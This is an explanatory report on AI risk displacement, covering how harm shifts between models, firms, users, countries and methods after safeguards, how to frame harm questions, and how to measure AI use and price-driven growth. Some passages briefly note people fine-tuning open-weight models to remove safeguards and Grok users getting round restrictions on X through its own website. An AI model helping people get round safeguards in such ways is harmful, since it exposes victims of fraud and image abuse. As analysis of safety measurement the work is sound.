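# How AI risk moves between models, firms, users and countries, and how to measure whether it is falling

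## What it means for AI risk to move rather than fall

AI risk is displaced when harm moves from one AI system, company, group of people or country to another after someone tries to prevent it. Developers of chatbots and image generators train their models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of people who misuse them. Governments add bans and laws. Any of these measures can work where it applies and still leave as much harm overall as before, because the people it stopped went elsewhere. Even a real fall in harm at one company therefore does not show that people are safer.

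Harm means a bad outcome that someone can count, such as a fraud, an injury or a dangerous reply. Exposure is the number of opportunities for that harm to occur, measured in users, conversations, tasks or, for a self-driving car, miles. The harm rate is harm divided by exposure. Total harm is exposure multiplied by the harm rate, summed over every place where the harm can occur. A company can calculate a harm rate from its own records, but total harm is harder to calculate because it requires everyone's records.

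The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, so risk covers more than the harms already counted. The number of past frauds is a fair guide to the risk of fraud. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the count is zero before and after any safety measure, and only its probability can change. The arithmetic below still holds if expected harms replace counted ones, but the inputs are then estimates that experts may dispute.

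A safeguard is any measure meant to lower the harm rate, such as refusal training, monitoring or account bans. How much it can do depends on who holds the model. People can reach a closed model only through an interface that its developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, fix faults or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, then run and modify it, and its developer cannot recall the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned (trained further) thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Cleverly worded prompts can get round the safeguards of both closed and open-weight models.

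### What a protective measure can do

Suppose a safeguard prevents 100 harms at one service, compared with what would have happened there without it. Its total effect also depends on how many harms it adds or prevents everywhere else.

| Result | Change at the service | Change elsewhere | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Partial displacement | −100 | +50 | −50 |
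| Full displacement | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| Net increase | −100 | +130 | +30 |
| Spillover benefit | −100 | −20 | −120 |

Displacement is harm that a measure moves instead of preventing. A spillover benefit is a fall in harm outside the place where the measure applies; criminologists call it diffusion of benefits. It might happen if a company that bans a fraud ring shares details of the ring with its competitors, or if the fraudsters give up because they assume every other service has tightened its controls too.

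The figures for partial displacement come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, a US centre that publishes guides for police. The centre uses them to point out that when a measure moves half of the harm, it still prevents the other half, which critics of safeguards often miss. Total harm can also rise because people may move to a place with weaker safeguards than the one they left, or with no one watching.

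Counting incidents alone can make the remaining harm look larger or smaller than it is. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing distinguishes benign displacement, where the new harm is less serious than the harm it replaces, from malign displacement, where it is more serious or falls on more vulnerable people. Fifty frauds against pensioners could easily be worse than a hundred against banks. The centre also uses "displacement" only for people who change their own behaviour. If police arrest one dealer and another takes over the corner, that is replacement. The distinction hardly matters for total harm, but an investigator who follows only the banned accounts would miss replacement entirely.

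Rising harm at other services can also be mistaken for displacement, especially while AI use is growing fast. Harm there will often rise for reasons unrelated to the safeguard, and only the increase beyond what would have happened anyway is displacement. Estimating that increase requires a comparison group, a place the safeguard did not affect.

### The directions in which it can move

The most familiar case is movement between models. A closed model refuses a request, so the person takes it to an open-weight model whose safeguards someone has removed. Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves, and that the concern is the few who are highly motivated. If so, a refusal deters casual users, but determined users, who may be more dangerous, switch to another model.

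Harm can also move between firms. After Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, barred teenagers from talking to them, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found Reddit threads full of teenage users pleading for alternatives, and smaller developers trying to attract them. This is good evidence of demand and supply, but it does not show how many teenagers switched or whether they came to more harm on the services they switched to.

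Movement onto users is harder to see. When a developer makes a model more accurate, staff at a business that relies on it may stop checking its answers, so the remaining errors reach customers. Researchers call the staff's reaction risk compensation. Risk moves more visibly between countries, as when one government restricts access to a model and residents sign up with a provider abroad under a laxer regulator. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, expects this wherever governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative.

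Risk can move to a different method while the model, the firm and the user stay the same. In late December 2025, around half of a sample of 20,000 images that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, generated on the social network X showed people in minimal attire. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share was below 10% by mid-January. But Grok's own website and app would still produce far more explicit images than X would, and Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reports that users could bypass the restrictions on X by going there directly. Finding out whether many users did so would require a count of requests on the website before and after the restrictions.

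Last, harm can move to a later date. If today's closed models refuse a person's request, that person may wait until an open-weight model can do the same task. This delay is known as the capability lag.

### Where the idea comes from

Criminologists have long debated displacement, because guarding a street achieves little if burglars just move to the next one. Most of the evidence suggests that crime does not simply move. Guerette and Bowers's 2008 review of crime-prevention projects, as summarised by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, found displacement in 26% of the instances where evaluators had looked for it. It found diffusion of benefits, in which a project also reduces crime it did not target, in 27%.

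Writers on AI tend to be more pessimistic. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that rules aimed at particular uses or technical features push risk "from visible to opaque actors" and into unregulated domains, so that harm appears to fall while it rises elsewhere. The argument is conceptual and includes no data. Gomes cites some, including a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that bans don't stop all use, but not how much use there would have been without them, which could well be a great deal more.

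It is uncertain how far the crime findings apply to AI. A burglar kept out of one street has to find another and learn its risks, and this effort is a large part of why displacement is often incomplete. If one chatbot refuses a request, the user can paste it into another within seconds. The comparison with burglary is closer when the alternative takes real skill or equipment to use.

Road engineers had a similar dispute over "accident migration". Commercial Motor's *Do accidents move down the road* (1984) reported a Middlesex Polytechnic study of 133 accident blackspots in London. Accidents at those sites fell by 22% over the three years after safety work, and rose by 10% on neighbouring roads and junctions. One percentage can't be subtracted from the other because they have different bases. If the neighbouring roads had started with 2.2 times as many accidents as the blackspots, the rise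 would have cancelled the fall.

A more basic doubt was whether accidents had migrated at all. Engineers choose blackspots after an unusually high number of accidents. That number will usually fall even without treatment, while accidents rise again on neighbouring roads that had unusually few by chance. This is called regression to the mean, and it can look exactly like migration. *Accident Migration*, a reply to Boyle and Wright's paper on blackspots, pointed out that the apparent migration occurred even around treatments that drivers could not see, and so could hardly have reacted to. *Highway improvements and maintenance* compared 2,000 treated sites on rural roads in the UK with untreated sites and found no evidence of real migration.

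That does not show that the treatments worked. *Evaluations of road accident blackspot treatment* showed that studies allowing for both regression to the mean and the migration of accidents to nearby sites found no net fall in accidents. AI companies, too, often add safeguards just after a scandal, when harm is unusually high and likely to fall on its own.

Climate policy supplies the third precedent. When one country charges for carbon emissions, production can move to countries with less strict rules, an effect known as carbon leakage (Council of the EU, *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*). *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) estimated leakage rates for manufacturing in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The median was about 3% and the average 14%, because most industries leaked little and a few, including basic metals,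 leaked a lot. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed modelling studies and found that leakage was typically lower when emissions trading schemes covered more of the world's emissions. The same should hold for AI, since a rule that covers most providers leaves fewer places for risk to move.

### A worked example

Pollution research also has a method for splitting a change in total harm into its causes. Suppose AI service A is popular and fairly safe, while service B is small and three times as harmful per use. Total use then doubles and ends up split evenly between them, and A's harm per use halves.

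| | Uses before (millions) | Harms per million before | Harms before | Uses after (millions) | Harms per million after | Harms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | 80 | 10 | 800 | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| Service B | 20 | 30 | 600 | 100 | 30 | 3,000 |
| Both | 100 | 14 | 1,400 | 200 | 17.5 | 3,500 |

Neither service became less safe. A can truthfully report that it halved its harm rate and cut its harms from 800 to 500 while gaining users, and B that its rate did not change. Yet the average rate rose from 14 to 17.5 per million, and total harm grew by a factor of 2.5.

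To see why, write total harm as total use multiplied by the average rate, where the average weights each service's rate by its share of use:

total harm = total use × (A's share × A's rate + B's share × B's rate)

Changing one thing at a time splits the rise into three parts. If use had doubled with the old shares and rates, harm would have doubled to 2,800, so growth in use accounts for +1,400. Moving the shares from 80:20 to 50:50, still at the old rates, raises harm to 100 × 10 + 100 × 30 = 4,000, so the change of mix accounts for +1,200. Lowering A's rate from 10 to 5 then reduces harm to 3,500, so the safer service accounts for −500. The three parts add up to the full rise of 2,100.

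The order of the steps affects the split. If A's rate falls before the shares move, the improvement applies to 160 million uses instead of 100 million and contributes −800, while the change of mix contributes +1,500. *A Direct Estimate of the Technique Effect* (Levinson, 2014) deals with the same problem in American factories, whose output grew by 35% between 1990 and 2008 while their emissions of six air pollutants fell by 52 to 69%. Levinson calculated the improvement twice, using the 1990 mix of industries and then the 2008 mix. For sulphur dioxide the answers were close, a fall of 68% or 71% in pollution per dollar of output. For every pollutant, cleaner production explained more than 90% of the improvement, and a shift towards less polluting industries explained little. The two answers differ more in the invented example because the shares of use changed so much, and an honest analyst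 would report both.

Whether A's safeguard reduced total harm depends on why the mix changed, which the split does not show. If users went to B because B cut its prices, they would have gone anyway, and the safeguard prevented 500 harms. If they went because A's new refusals annoyed them, then without the safeguard the shares would have stayed at 80:20 and total harm would have been 2,800, so the safeguard added 700 harms. Criminologists summarise such effects with a ratio called the displacement quotient, but calculating it also requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

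Even the −500 may not reflect a real improvement. Levinson warned that each industry category contains cleaner and dirtier sub-industries, so a shift among them can look like an improvement in technique. The same can happen with an AI service's users. If a small group of abusers caused half of A's harms and all of them left for B, A's rate would roughly halve with no change to the product, and B's rate might not rise if enough harmless users joined at the same time. Distinguishing this from a working safeguard requires comparing the harm rate among users who stayed with A before and after the drop.

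## Defining the harm, the people exposed and the places it could move to

The question "Is AI getting riskier?" doesn't specify what to count or where. It could refer to chatbots or self-driving cars, to deaths or lost savings, to the danger of each use or total harm, and the answer could easily be yes for one and no for another. Once someone has decided what to count and where, splitting a rise in total harm into its causes is simple arithmetic.

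*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fixed form for such questions, called SORT. It specifies the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe (the period of observation). The resulting question is how many of these harms occur per year among the subjects exposed in this way. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors frame a clinical question by patient, intervention, comparison and outcome.

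### One question, several answers

Mengesha and colleagues put the question "Is AI making investment scams worse?" in SORT form: among US residents exposed to online investment scams that use deepfakes (AI-generated video, images or voices), how many lose money per calendar year? The best available data are complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which received about 48,000 investment fraud complaints in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025.

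Whether the harm rate rose depends on what counts as exposure. If being online counts, about 249 million American adults were exposed in both years, and complaints per person rose by half. If only an approach from a scammer counts, nobody knows how many there were. Mengesha and colleagues think it more likely than not that approaches grew faster than losses, which would mean that the average approach has become less harmful.

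The choice of risk event matters just as much. In 2025, about 4,400 of the investment complaints mentioned AI, while about 62,000 concerned "pig butchering", a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Counting pig butchering complaints gives a figure 14 times as large as counting those that mention AI, and only the pig butchering count has a 2024 figure for comparison.

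Narrowing the subject to pensioners would make the answer more useful to a charity that protects them, but many records omit the victim's age. Mengesha and colleagues suggest searching a database of AI incidents and comparing the number of cases that fit the whole question with the number that fit only part of it. If the partial matches far outnumber the full ones, the question is probably too specific. Comparing whole years can also mislead, because it would hide a surge in spring that a new safeguard had ended by autumn.

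### Drawing the boundary

SORT does not include a boundary, the set of places to count when asking whether total harm fell. Anyone who uses it to judge a safeguard draws one anyway, perhaps without noticing. The deepfake question covers US residents, so scams are not counted if the scammers switch to targeting Canadians or go back to emails written without AI. In both cases, the measured harm falls while people continue to lose money.

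Writers for the Knight First Amendment Institute criticize a pattern across AI governance in which each company reduces the hazards in its own component and no one checks whether the harm fell. They would start from the harm and work back to everything that contributes to it. This is difficult, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) counts boundary-setting among the field's unsolved problems, because companies build on one another's models and have no standard way to list who depends on whom.

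A practical first step is to identify the person or firm the safeguard stops and what they could do instead. Hamilton-Smith faced this problem in *Anticipated Consequences*, when monitoring more than 160 anti-burglary projects for the British government. Research on burglars suggests that they mostly take the easiest of what seem to be endless alternatives. A 1994 review of 55 studies found that, where displacement occurred, offenders had moved to a new place in 53% of cases and switched to a different type of offence in only 35%.

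The offender's motive narrows the list further. A joyrider whose favourite car gets better locks will probably try another car that joyriders like, which may not be one that thieves strip for parts. Similarly, a scammer might switch to any fraud that pays, but someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate needs a tool that makes images.

Suppose a video generator starts refusing to imitate celebrities. An illustrative ranking of a scammer's substitutes, easiest first, might be:

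| Substitute | What switching takes | Where the harm would show up |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the request | A few minutes | The same service's logs |
| Use a rival service | An account | Rivals' abuse reports |
| Go back to scripts without deepfakes | No new skill, but perhaps a lower success rate | Complaints that do not mention AI |
| Run an open-weight model | Technical skill and a powerful computer | Fraud complaints only, since no company keeps logs |
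| Take up another kind of fraud | New methods and contacts | Other categories of fraud |

Where evidence on switching exists, it should replace guesses like these. In a survey for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% of 170 active users of chat assistants used at least two, so most could move to a rival without opening a new account. People who left ChatGPT spread out over several competitors, so an investigator who watched only one would miss much of the movement. Businesses also switch easily. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, and found that apps commonly use several models at once. Some new models mostly took users from rivals, while others mostly attracted new users, so growth at a substitute does not prove that anyone moved there.

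The list should also include whatever helps people find a substitute. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps the technologies behind AI-made intimate images, including search engines, app stores and advertising platforms as well as the image tools. It cites an audit in which searches such as "undress app" on Google, Yahoo and Bing all led to a "nudifier" within the first 20 results, so a user who lost access to one tool could find another with a single search.

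Nobody can follow every substitute. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* gives three tests for choosing which places to watch. A place should have a logical reason to attract displacement, be proportionate in size to the place where the measure applied, and be unaffected by other interventions. The centre also suggests using more than one area, perhaps a small one and a larger one.

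### Too narrow and too wide

Counting deepfake pornography on only one site can show a fall to zero when people have moved elsewhere. After Reddit banned its deepfakes forum, many members moved to a dedicated site, MrDeepfakes. That site shut down in 2025, about a week after it became clear that a US law criminalising such images would pass. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined three other forums, using other kinds of pornography there as a comparison, and found that both sharing of deepfakes and requests for them rose afterwards.

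A similar thing happened with the models that make the images. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing these models, banned those that imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had uploaded over 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. This count doesn't show how many images people made with the models afterwards.

Counting harm everywhere can hide a real movement in ordinary variation. Weisburd and Green, in *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, looked for displaced crime around hot spots in Minneapolis where police had stepped up patrols. They searched within two blocks of each hot spot, as a compromise between missing crime that moved further and losing it in the total. Even that area was large. At one hot spot, emergency calls about crime changed by 49 in a year, while the surrounding blocks had 1,116. If all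 49 had moved there, calls in those blocks would have risen by about 4%, which is hard to tell from chance. Displacement and spillover benefits can also cancel out within a large area, leaving no visible change.

National fraud figures are even worse for detecting this kind of shift. If a safeguard pushed 500 scams a year from one service to others, those scams would make up 0.7% of the FBI's 73,000 investment complaints, a total that had just grown by 25,000. An investigator would have a better chance of finding them on the two or three services the scammers would most likely switch to.

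### Events, victims or severity

Those FBI complaints rose about 1.5-fold between 2024 and 2025, but the money lost rose only 1.3-fold, from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. The average loss per complaint therefore fell from roughly $137,000 to $118,000. Victims are much harder to count than complaints or reported losses. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of people who fall for mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, so there may be 20 times as many victims as complaints.

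The unit of counting matters even more in news-based databases, because an entry can describe one victim or an entire campaign. Mengesha and colleagues found 13 entries on deepfake investment scams in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 21 for 2025. They estimated that those entries covered 13 to 1,101 individual harms for 2024 and 23 to 970,166 for 2025.

When harm may have moved, measuring it in a single unit can make the result look better or worse than it is. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed a pro-Trump forum, r/The_Donald, to its own website after Reddit stopped most members from posting. Daily posts fell by 55% and daily users by 65%, but posts per user rose by 31%. Among posts that named the group's favourite targets, the toxic share rose by 42%. If posts naming those targets did not become a larger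 share of all posts, the number of toxic ones still fell by about a third, because there were far fewer posts overall. Posts per user rose mostly because casual members stayed behind; members whom the researchers could match across the two sites posted less than before. A smaller but more hostile group might still do more damage, for instance by organising harassment, and counting posts can't show whether it does.

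### Compared with what

The medical version of the form requires doctors to name a comparison. SORT has no such requirement, and Mengesha and colleagues compare one period with the next. That suits a question about trends, but companies and regulators often want to know a model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers measured marginal risk against human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models.

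A world without AI is the right baseline for asking whether AI has done harm overall. For self-driving cars, that means the crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate such a baseline from historical frequencies and case studies, with experts checking the results. This method works poorly for biological catastrophe because, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains, nobody can test the experts' figures against outcomes. Experiments can supply some of the missing evidence. In 2024 the research organisation RAND compared attack plans from teams with a language model and teams with only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference in the plans' viability, though that result applies only to the models of the time.

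Last year's AI is an easier baseline, but it can hide a cumulative rise in risk. If every new model adds 10% to the risk of the one before, each looks acceptable, but after five releases the risk has risen by 61%. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases can add up.

Rivals' AI is the baseline most closely tied to displacement, and some companies' safety rules take it into account. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the added risk of an open-weight model as minimal if the model only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, but it also reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and rivals. The reasoning can also become circular, because a company that says refusing is pointless since users would go elsewhere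 has assumed full displacement when it should measure it, and if every company reasons this way, none will refuse.

None of these baselines shows what a particular safeguard did. That requires a comparison group.

### Why misuse is harder to frame than accidents

US regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars, and companies know roughly how far the cars have driven. Cyberattackers don't report their attempts, and failed attacks mostly go unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues faced this problem when they asked how many large financial firms suffered data breaches through AI-enabled attacks. In Verizon's annual data, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 from one year to the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Nearly all the recorded incidents at large firms were successful breaches, probably because firms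 deal with failed attacks privately. No source recorded which attacks had used AI.

Attackers also choose their route, and the most committed are the hardest to predict. Hamilton-Smith cites evidence that offenders with longer and more serious criminal careers are more likely to shift their offending when blocked, and are more flexible about how they do it. A ranking of substitutes based on ordinary users may therefore be least accurate for the people who do the most harm.

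Incomplete records can still show a trend if they capture the same share of cases in both periods. If one victim in 20 reports to the FBI each year, for example, a 50% rise in complaints reflects a 50% rise in victims. But if a safeguard drives scammers towards places or victims with lower reporting rates, that share falls, and harm that has only moved looks as if it was prevented.

### When to give no answer

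Mengesha and colleagues sort estimates of harm and exposure into four tiers, according to the evidence available.

| Tier | Method | Example from their case studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | Reported US crashes involving self-driving cars: 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025 |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | Miles those cars drove, pieced together from industry totals and company announcements |
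| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors |
| 4 | Abstain | AI-enabled breaches at large financial firms |

The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the answer. The crash counts are tier 1, but the mileage is tier 2, so confidence in the crash rate is only medium.

An analyst should abstain when the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest, or when experts cannot agree. Mengesha and colleagues don't derive this threshold, but some limit is needed because a safeguard that halved the harm couldn't be detected if the estimates before and after could each be wrong by a factor of 100. The plausible range is wide for facial recognition. Public records contain a handful of wrongful arrests a year, against about 60,000 searches by seven federal agencies over roughly five years, and state and local police, who do most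 of the searching, publish no overall count. Mengesha and colleagues left this case unclassified and suggested asking experts or requiring police to disclose more.

Abstaining can also show whom to ask next. Financial firms already report breaches to government authorities, which may have enough data to answer the question about cyberattacks that could not be answered from public sources.

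## Measuring how fast use grows as prices fall

Checking whether AI use has grown faster than harm rates have fallen requires measuring how much AI is used, and no public measure covers all use.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Users | People who open a service in a week or month | How much each person does, and overlap between services |
| Conversations | Separate exchanges with a chatbot | Their length, and AI built into other software |
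| Tokens | Pieces of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes | What the text was for |
| Tasks | Jobs that people hand to an AI | Their size, which can be seconds or days of work |
| Downloads | Copies of an open-weight model's files | Whether anyone ran them, and how often |
| Revenue | What customers pay | Free use, and use inside the developer |
| Computing capacity | The chips available | Whether the chips serve users, train models or sit idle |

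The right measure of use depends on the harm. An investigator would want to count conversations when studying dangerous replies, and tasks or, better, actions when studying AI systems that delete the wrong files. AI companies rarely publish counts of conversations or tasks, so most analysts count users and tokens instead.

### Users and tokens give different answers

OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users at DevDay in September 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had just over 800 million in October 2025. Rijo reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) that Google's Gemini app grew at a similar pace, from 650 million monthly users to over a billion in a year. Adding the two companies' figures would count many people twice, since most active users of chat assistants use more than one. Bengio and colleagues put adoption at over 50% of the population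 in some countries but probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Harm in a country can therefore rise just because its people have started using AI.

In the year that the Gemini app's users grew by 54%, the tokens that Google's models processed for outside developers grew about 4.5-fold, from 7 billion to nearly 32 billion a minute. The developers and the app's users are mostly different people, so the gap doesn't show that each person did more. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said that the app's daily users had tripled in a year, which is better evidence that each person did more.

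Google's total across all its products grew even faster. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) gives 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024, 480 trillion in 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, a roughly 50-fold rise followed by a 7-fold one. Many of these tokens come from the AI summaries in Google's search results, which people receive without asking. Skimming a summary is a very different exposure from having a long conversation about medication.

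*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, cites an estimate that worldwide use is 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter and growing about tenfold a year. It calculates that the capacity to run a model of fixed size grows only 3.4-fold a year. Use can outgrow capacity for a while if companies have spare chips or switch to smaller models, but Epoch AI does not know the average size of the models in use. Not all capacity serves users, either. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about equally between research and serving its products, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

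These differences can reverse a conclusion about safety. Suppose that in one year harms from chatbots tripled, the number of users grew by half, and the number of tokens grew tenfold. Harm per user would have doubled, while harm per token would have fallen by 70%. An investigator who has no count of conversations should report both results.

The closest public substitute for such a count is an estimate of prompts by the analytics firm Comscore. Rijo reports that ChatGPT's share of prompts to seven assistants in the US fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. A shift this large could change average harm even if none of the assistants changed. However, Comscore did not disclose the size of its panel.

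### When one user runs a hundred agents

Counting users measured AI use tolerably well when each user was a person typing questions. But an AI agent carries out a task over many steps, and one person can run many agents at once. Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer who created the agent software OpenClaw, ran 100 coding agents for 30 days at a cost of $1.3 million. According to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, this is about $13,000 per agent, far more than any subscription covers, because companies design subscriptions for people working at human speed. daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* reports that the agents made 7.6 million requests for a team of three. A count of weekly users would include only those three people, even though the agents made about 84,000 requests per person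 per day.

OpenAI's researchers now work in a similar way. Until June 2026, their agents ran for less total time than the researchers worked. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 standard workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used over $600 of tokens a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used over $7,000. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) read OpenAI's chart as showing a median near zero in February and about $150 in June. He guessed that the jump in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the jump may reflect a higher price per token rather than more work.

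None of this use inside AI companies appears in public user counts or in revenue, and outsiders learn about it only when a company chooses to publish figures. This gap is serious because staff often use a new model before anyone else can.

Longer tasks also contain more chances for something to go wrong. If a single answer or step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, a task of 1,000 independent steps has nearly a 10% chance of causing harm at least once. When nobody is watching, an early mistake can also spoil later steps. But agents don't yet work entirely alone. OpenAI found that people had intervened in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

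Counting tokens captures some of this activity but can exaggerate it. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 700 million each. Epoch AI assumes the models read 25 tokens for every one they wrote. An agent that rereads the same long file at every step uses many tokens without creating many new opportunities for harm.

Better models can have the opposite effect. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on a set of very hard mathematics problems in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Exposure measured in tokens fell by nearly 90% while the work stayed the same. Companies that run agents could avoid both problems by using their logs to count actions with outside effects, such as payments, deletions and messages sent.

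### Open-weight models on private computers

Open-weight models account for a growing share of use where usage data is public. On the OpenRouter marketplace, their share of tokens rose from about a third in late 2025 to a majority in 2026, according to NeuronFeed's summary of a Mozilla report. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that total traffic from the leading vendors grew 11-fold in the year to April 2026, and that the share of Chinese labs, which mostly release open weights, rose from 15% to 52%.

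OpenRouter suits developers who compare prices and switch often, so its customers are not typical. Many companies that are happy with one closed model buy it directly from its developer. Shares of tokens also differ greatly from shares of spending. CodeSOTA notes that some vendors' tokens cost 10 to 30 times as much as others'. If every token from outside China cost 20 times as much as a Chinese one, the Chinese labs' 52% of tokens would account for only about 5% of spending.

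Download counts give only a rough measure of how much people use models they run themselves. Pichai said in July 2026 that people had downloaded Google's Gemma open models over 900 million times. A downloaded model may never be used, or it may let a company serve millions of customers. Automated systems can also download the same files repeatedly. Gomes points out that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run open-weight models on their own computers, without the monitoring that cloud services allow.

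For an investigator looking for displaced harm, the lack of data on private use is the most serious gap, since people whom a closed model refuses may switch to models they can run privately. If private use made up only 5% of all use but had ten times the harm rate of the rest, it would cause about a third of all harm. Surveys could narrow the range of estimates, though people who misuse a model are unlikely to admit it.

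### How fast prices are falling

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level and the test. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

That estimate used the price per token, which understates the cost of newer models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model with half the price per token costs twice as much to use if it needs four times as many tokens. Epoch AI's February 2026 article acknowledges this weakness and suggests that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

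Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues reached the same range more carefully in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest available price per token, then compared models with similar scores. On the science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models but only 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group. If that pattern holds for dangerous abilities, one that only the best models have today could become cheap to use within a year or two.

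The price people pay falls more slowly, because they keep moving to better models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a whole test stayed flat or rose, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. Both rates are much slower than a 5- to 10-fold fall each year, probably because the models in each tier also improved.

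### From lower prices to more use

Price elasticity measures how strongly use responds to price. For small changes, it is the percentage change in use divided by the percentage change in price. For changes as large as these, economists use logarithms:

elasticity = ln(use after ÷ use before) ÷ ln(price after ÷ price before)

Suppose the price of a task falls to one fortieth and total spending doubles. Use equals spending divided by price, so it rises 2 × 40 = 80-fold, and the elasticity is ln 80 ÷ ln(1/40), or about −1.19. The same price cut would have very different effects at other elasticities:

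| Elasticity | Change in use | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6.3-fold rise | 84% fall |
| −1 | 40-fold rise | None |
| −1.19 | 80-fold rise | Doubles |

When a technology becomes more efficient and therefore cheaper to use, people use more of it, which offsets some or all of the saving and can even exceed it. Economists call this the rebound effect. For example, if each AI task needs one fortieth of the electricity but people run 80 times as many tasks, electricity use doubles. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists the rebound effect among the mechanisms that amplify AI's environmental harm.

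The same arithmetic applies to other harms. If use rises 80-fold, a safeguard that halves the harm per use still leaves total harm 40 times higher than before. To keep total harm from rising, the safeguard would have to cut harm per use by 98.75%. Cheaper models also make safeguards cheaper to run, but that doesn't guarantee a reduction that large.

Falling prices don't account for all growth in use. Models also improved, and companies built them into products that people already had, so use would have grown somewhat even at constant prices. Shortages, on the other hand, limit growth. Pichai said in July that Google was still "supply constrained", so customers may have wanted more than they could get. A better estimate of the effect of price would compare a model whose price suddenly fell with a similar model whose price didn't.

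### Inferring volume from revenue

When a company publishes revenue but not use, its growth in volume can still be estimated:

growth in volume = growth in revenue ÷ growth in average price

Anthropic's revenue rose about 12-fold, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November 2026. If its average price per token stayed the same, customers bought about 12 times as many tokens. If the price halved, they bought about 24 times as many, and if it doubled because customers moved to more expensive models, they bought about 6 times as many.

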